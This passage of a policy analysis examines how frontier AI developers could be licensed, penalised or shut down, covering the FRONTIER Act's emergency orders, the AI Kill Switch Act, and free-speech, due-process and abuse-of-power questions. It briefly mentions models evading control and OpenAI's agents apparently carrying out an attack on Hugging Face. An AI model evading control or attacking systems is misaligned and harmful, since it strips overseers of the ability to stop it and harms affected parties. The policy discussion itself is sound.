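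Carrying out the threat can also do lasting harm. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm had to stop auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. Frontier AI has about as few large companies as accounting did.

Regulators can be tougher when customers have alternatives. ValuJet, a small airline, stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA, five weeks after one of its planes crashed in Florida. Its passengers could buy tickets from competitors. Chatbot users could switch in an afternoon, but rival companies may not have enough spare computing power to serve hundreds of millions of new users.

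Nuclear and aviation regulators mostly use penalties short of withdrawing a license. The NRC can send a notice of violation, fine a plant, add inspections or order specific changes. After workers found the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, it proposed a $5.45 million fine and kept the plant shut for about two years, until it was satisfied with the repairs and the management. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner kept its license, and replaced managers and retrained staff before restarting the plant.

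After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month, and it raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Airlines kept the aircraft they already had, but Boeing lost sales every month. The FAA had earlier taken back from Boeing's staff the job of certifying each new 737 MAX and 787.

An AI regulator could do much the same under a developer license. It could freeze new training runs or launches, limit the number of chips a company may use for training, or require approval for updates the company used to make on its own. A regulator could believably threaten these penalties because they would hurt the company a lot without taking anything away from existing users. Anthropic launched five models in 111 days in 2026, so a three-month freeze at that pace would block several launches.

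### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, including its internal use, if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The power would cover every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no revenue that is exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

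The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or make it apply only while a safeguard is missing. For example, a company might have to stop letting its model run programs on the open internet but could keep offering its chatbot. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

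The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse within a week of that decision unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could therefore expect a decision by about day 31 and an end to the provisional order by day 38. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

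A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to state in every order what would end it, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it.

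A judge might never consider whether the evidence supported a provisional order if the Secretary let it lapse without issuing a final one. Congress would get a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish it. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, well within the time a provisional order could last.

The bill handles altered models more thoroughly. An order would also, unless it said otherwise, cover fine-tuned or compressed versions, versions merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's answers. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. A cloud company hosting the model for the developer would have to comply once it knew of the order, but somebody who had downloaded the weights a year earlier and had no dealings with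 the developer would not have to.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than five hours, so its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a willful violation.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. An administration could probably get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign nationals, and using export controls, as the administration did in June.

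### The AI Kill Switch Act

Somebody must also be able to carry out an order to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents.

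Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the bill's financial thresholds and fines. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the incidents that would allow a shutdown order. The two bills differ on nearly every point.

| | FRONTIER Act emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
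| Who is covered | Anyone that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a model whose training compute cost over $100 million |
| What allows it | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
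| Highest civil fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act has a much lower damage threshold but seems mostly to apply after something has gone wrong. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm," which seems to allow earlier action than the triggers TechRepublic lists. Loss of control could at least justify an order before anyone was hurt.

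The revenue test fits internal use badly. If the $500 million has to come from the model itself, the bill would miss a new model that a company is still testing, which may not have earned anything. A switch also helps only once somebody knows which system to turn off. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so the duty would need to be paired with monitoring.

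A shutdown duty would be a sensible condition of a developer license or a permit for hosts. For open-weight models, Congress would have to say whether the duty covered only the copies a developer controls. If it covered every copy, no developer could meet it after publishing the weights.

The Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December and, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire with the current Congress in January.

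### Whether refusing a license restricts speech

A developer that lost its license would probably sue, partly on free speech grounds. The First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher expect the strength of the free speech argument to depend on what the government restricts.

They think a ban on publishing weights is the easiest to defend. Their main precedent concerns a researcher named Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated his source code as speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Nobody discusses a model's weights number by number, so the weights look more like object code. But the decision doesn't bind other courts.

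A deployment permit that denied API access to a whole group of users could draw lawsuits from them as well as from the developer. People use models to write, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the resulting text as the user's speech, even though a model probably has no speech rights of its own.

A developer license would mostly regulate conduct, such as testing and security. An appeals court in 2000 upheld a requirement that sellers of an automatic trading program register with the government. But a license that stopped a company's researchers from publishing their training methods would run into the strongest protection. For that, the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. It persuaded a judge in 1979, when he stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.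 The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. An outright ban on development comes closer to this kind of restraint than a license does, which could matter for the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

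Even if a court decided that a model was speech, a licensing law could survive. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A mandatory version of the administration's secret framework would fail the test of clear standards. The FRONTIER Act does well on three of the four safeguards, but its delay before court review seems most likely to be challenged.

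Judges would also look at what the regulator tests. A rule based on a model's hacking ability, applied regardless of what the model says about politics, has a fair chance of counting as content-neutral, and the government would then need to show only an important interest. Testing whether a model gives instructions for a bioweapon is harder to call neutral, so the government might have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. A license that depended on a model's political answers would be much harder to defend in court.

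### Power that has to come from Congress

A president can't create a licensing system by declaring one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to point to clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Whether to license frontier AI is surely such a question, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has general power to restrict the release of models.

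LawAI reached the same conclusion about a full licensing system, though it is less dismissive of existing powers. It disagrees with Mark and Scher most about the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports from developers. Mark and Scher read the act as a law for securing supplies and think it is too risky to rely on. LawAI finds the common legal objections to Biden's use of it weak, but says it would be unprecedentedly aggressive to use the act to decide which developers may have chips.

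Export controls can restrict a particular model, because showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But LawAI explains that these controls generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. The government can therefore use them against a hosted model, which the developer could switch off anyway, but generally not against an open-weight model once it is public.

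Congress would also have to let the agency move quickly. An important new rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting drafting, and an agency might need to repeat them whenever its safety tests changed. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. That would save time, but outsiders can use the comment period to object to a bad test, so it seems better to shorten the period than to remove it.

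### The hearing owed before a right is taken

The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects license holders much more than applicants. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a child had ridden her bicycle into the side of a Georgia clergyman's car. He had no insurance, so the state moved to suspend his driver's license unless he put up money for the possible damages. The Supreme Court ruled that Georgia first had to hold a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. Mark and Scher think an AI company could similarly demand a hearing before it lost its license.

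How much process the government owes a license holder depends on what the holder stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden a fuller hearing would place on the government. A company facing the loss of its developer license would have the strongest case for a fuller hearing, since its whole frontier business would be at stake, while one losing permission for a single service would have a weaker case. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it may when it destroys diseased food. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this pattern.

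Mark and Scher recommend licenses that expire, because a holder has no lasting right to something granted for a fixed term. They rely on the case of a professor whose university didn't have to explain why it let his one-year contract end. Expiring licenses make a regulator's job easier, but they also give a company that has to apply for renewal every year a reason to keep the administration happy, a drawback Mark and Scher don't dwell on.

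When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects a language model's output. No court had settled whether weights count as speech, or whether a safety test that examines a model's answers regulates content. It was also unclear whether a developer acquires a right to a model at approval or at some earlier point, such as after spending $1 billion on training. If it has such a right, the government might owe it compensation for blocking the release, a question Mark and Scher leave for others. A legislature can reduce some of this uncertainty by stating in the law that developers have no right to release a model before approval.

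### Keeping the power from being abused

A president who can block a model's release can use that power to reward friends. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election. It might also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to models' outputs as a condition of release.

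These cases are hypothetical, but he points out that when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the administration was already fighting the company in court over a Defense Department attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". With a secret process, outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions were justified.

Conner accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models. He wants Congress to attach mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to whichever legal power the president uses. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet his demands for disclosure and court review, but it contains no override. It leaves the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. That secretary would also appoint the AI security official whose advice the bill requires, and could ignore that advice.

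Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a president's order against his wishes would therefore usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress could instead make every restriction expire after, say, 180 days unless it passed a law extending it. That would protect companies better, but a dangerous model could return to the market if Congress didn't act in time.

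None of this would stop a regulator from favoring a company by not restricting a model it should restrict. The company won't sue, and its competitors may never find out. It would help if the regulator published the test results and reasons for approvals as well as refusals, with the dangerous details removed.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent AI agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission has five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules should make it harder to use the agency to punish a company for its politics. But President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of those grounds, and the same legal protection could be just as weak at a new AI agency.

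Critics of the nuclear model reply that the NRC blocked new reactors. The NRC opened in 1975, but no reactor first proposed after that date started up until Vogtle's third unit did in 2023. An agency that is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for electricity has a strong incentive to ask for more studies, and an AI agency would have the same incentive. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement.

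The NRC's record is better than it looks, however. Between 2012 and 2018 it approved combined licenses for 14 large reactors, and utilities finished only two of them. Cheap natural gas and enormous construction costs stopped most of the rest, although critics can fairly say that the NRC's rules contributed to those costs. Reviews as slow as the NRC's would do more damage in AI, where a model released three years late is worth almost nothing. An independent AI agency would therefore need legal deadlines for its decisions, and enough staff to meet them without approving applications just because time had run out.
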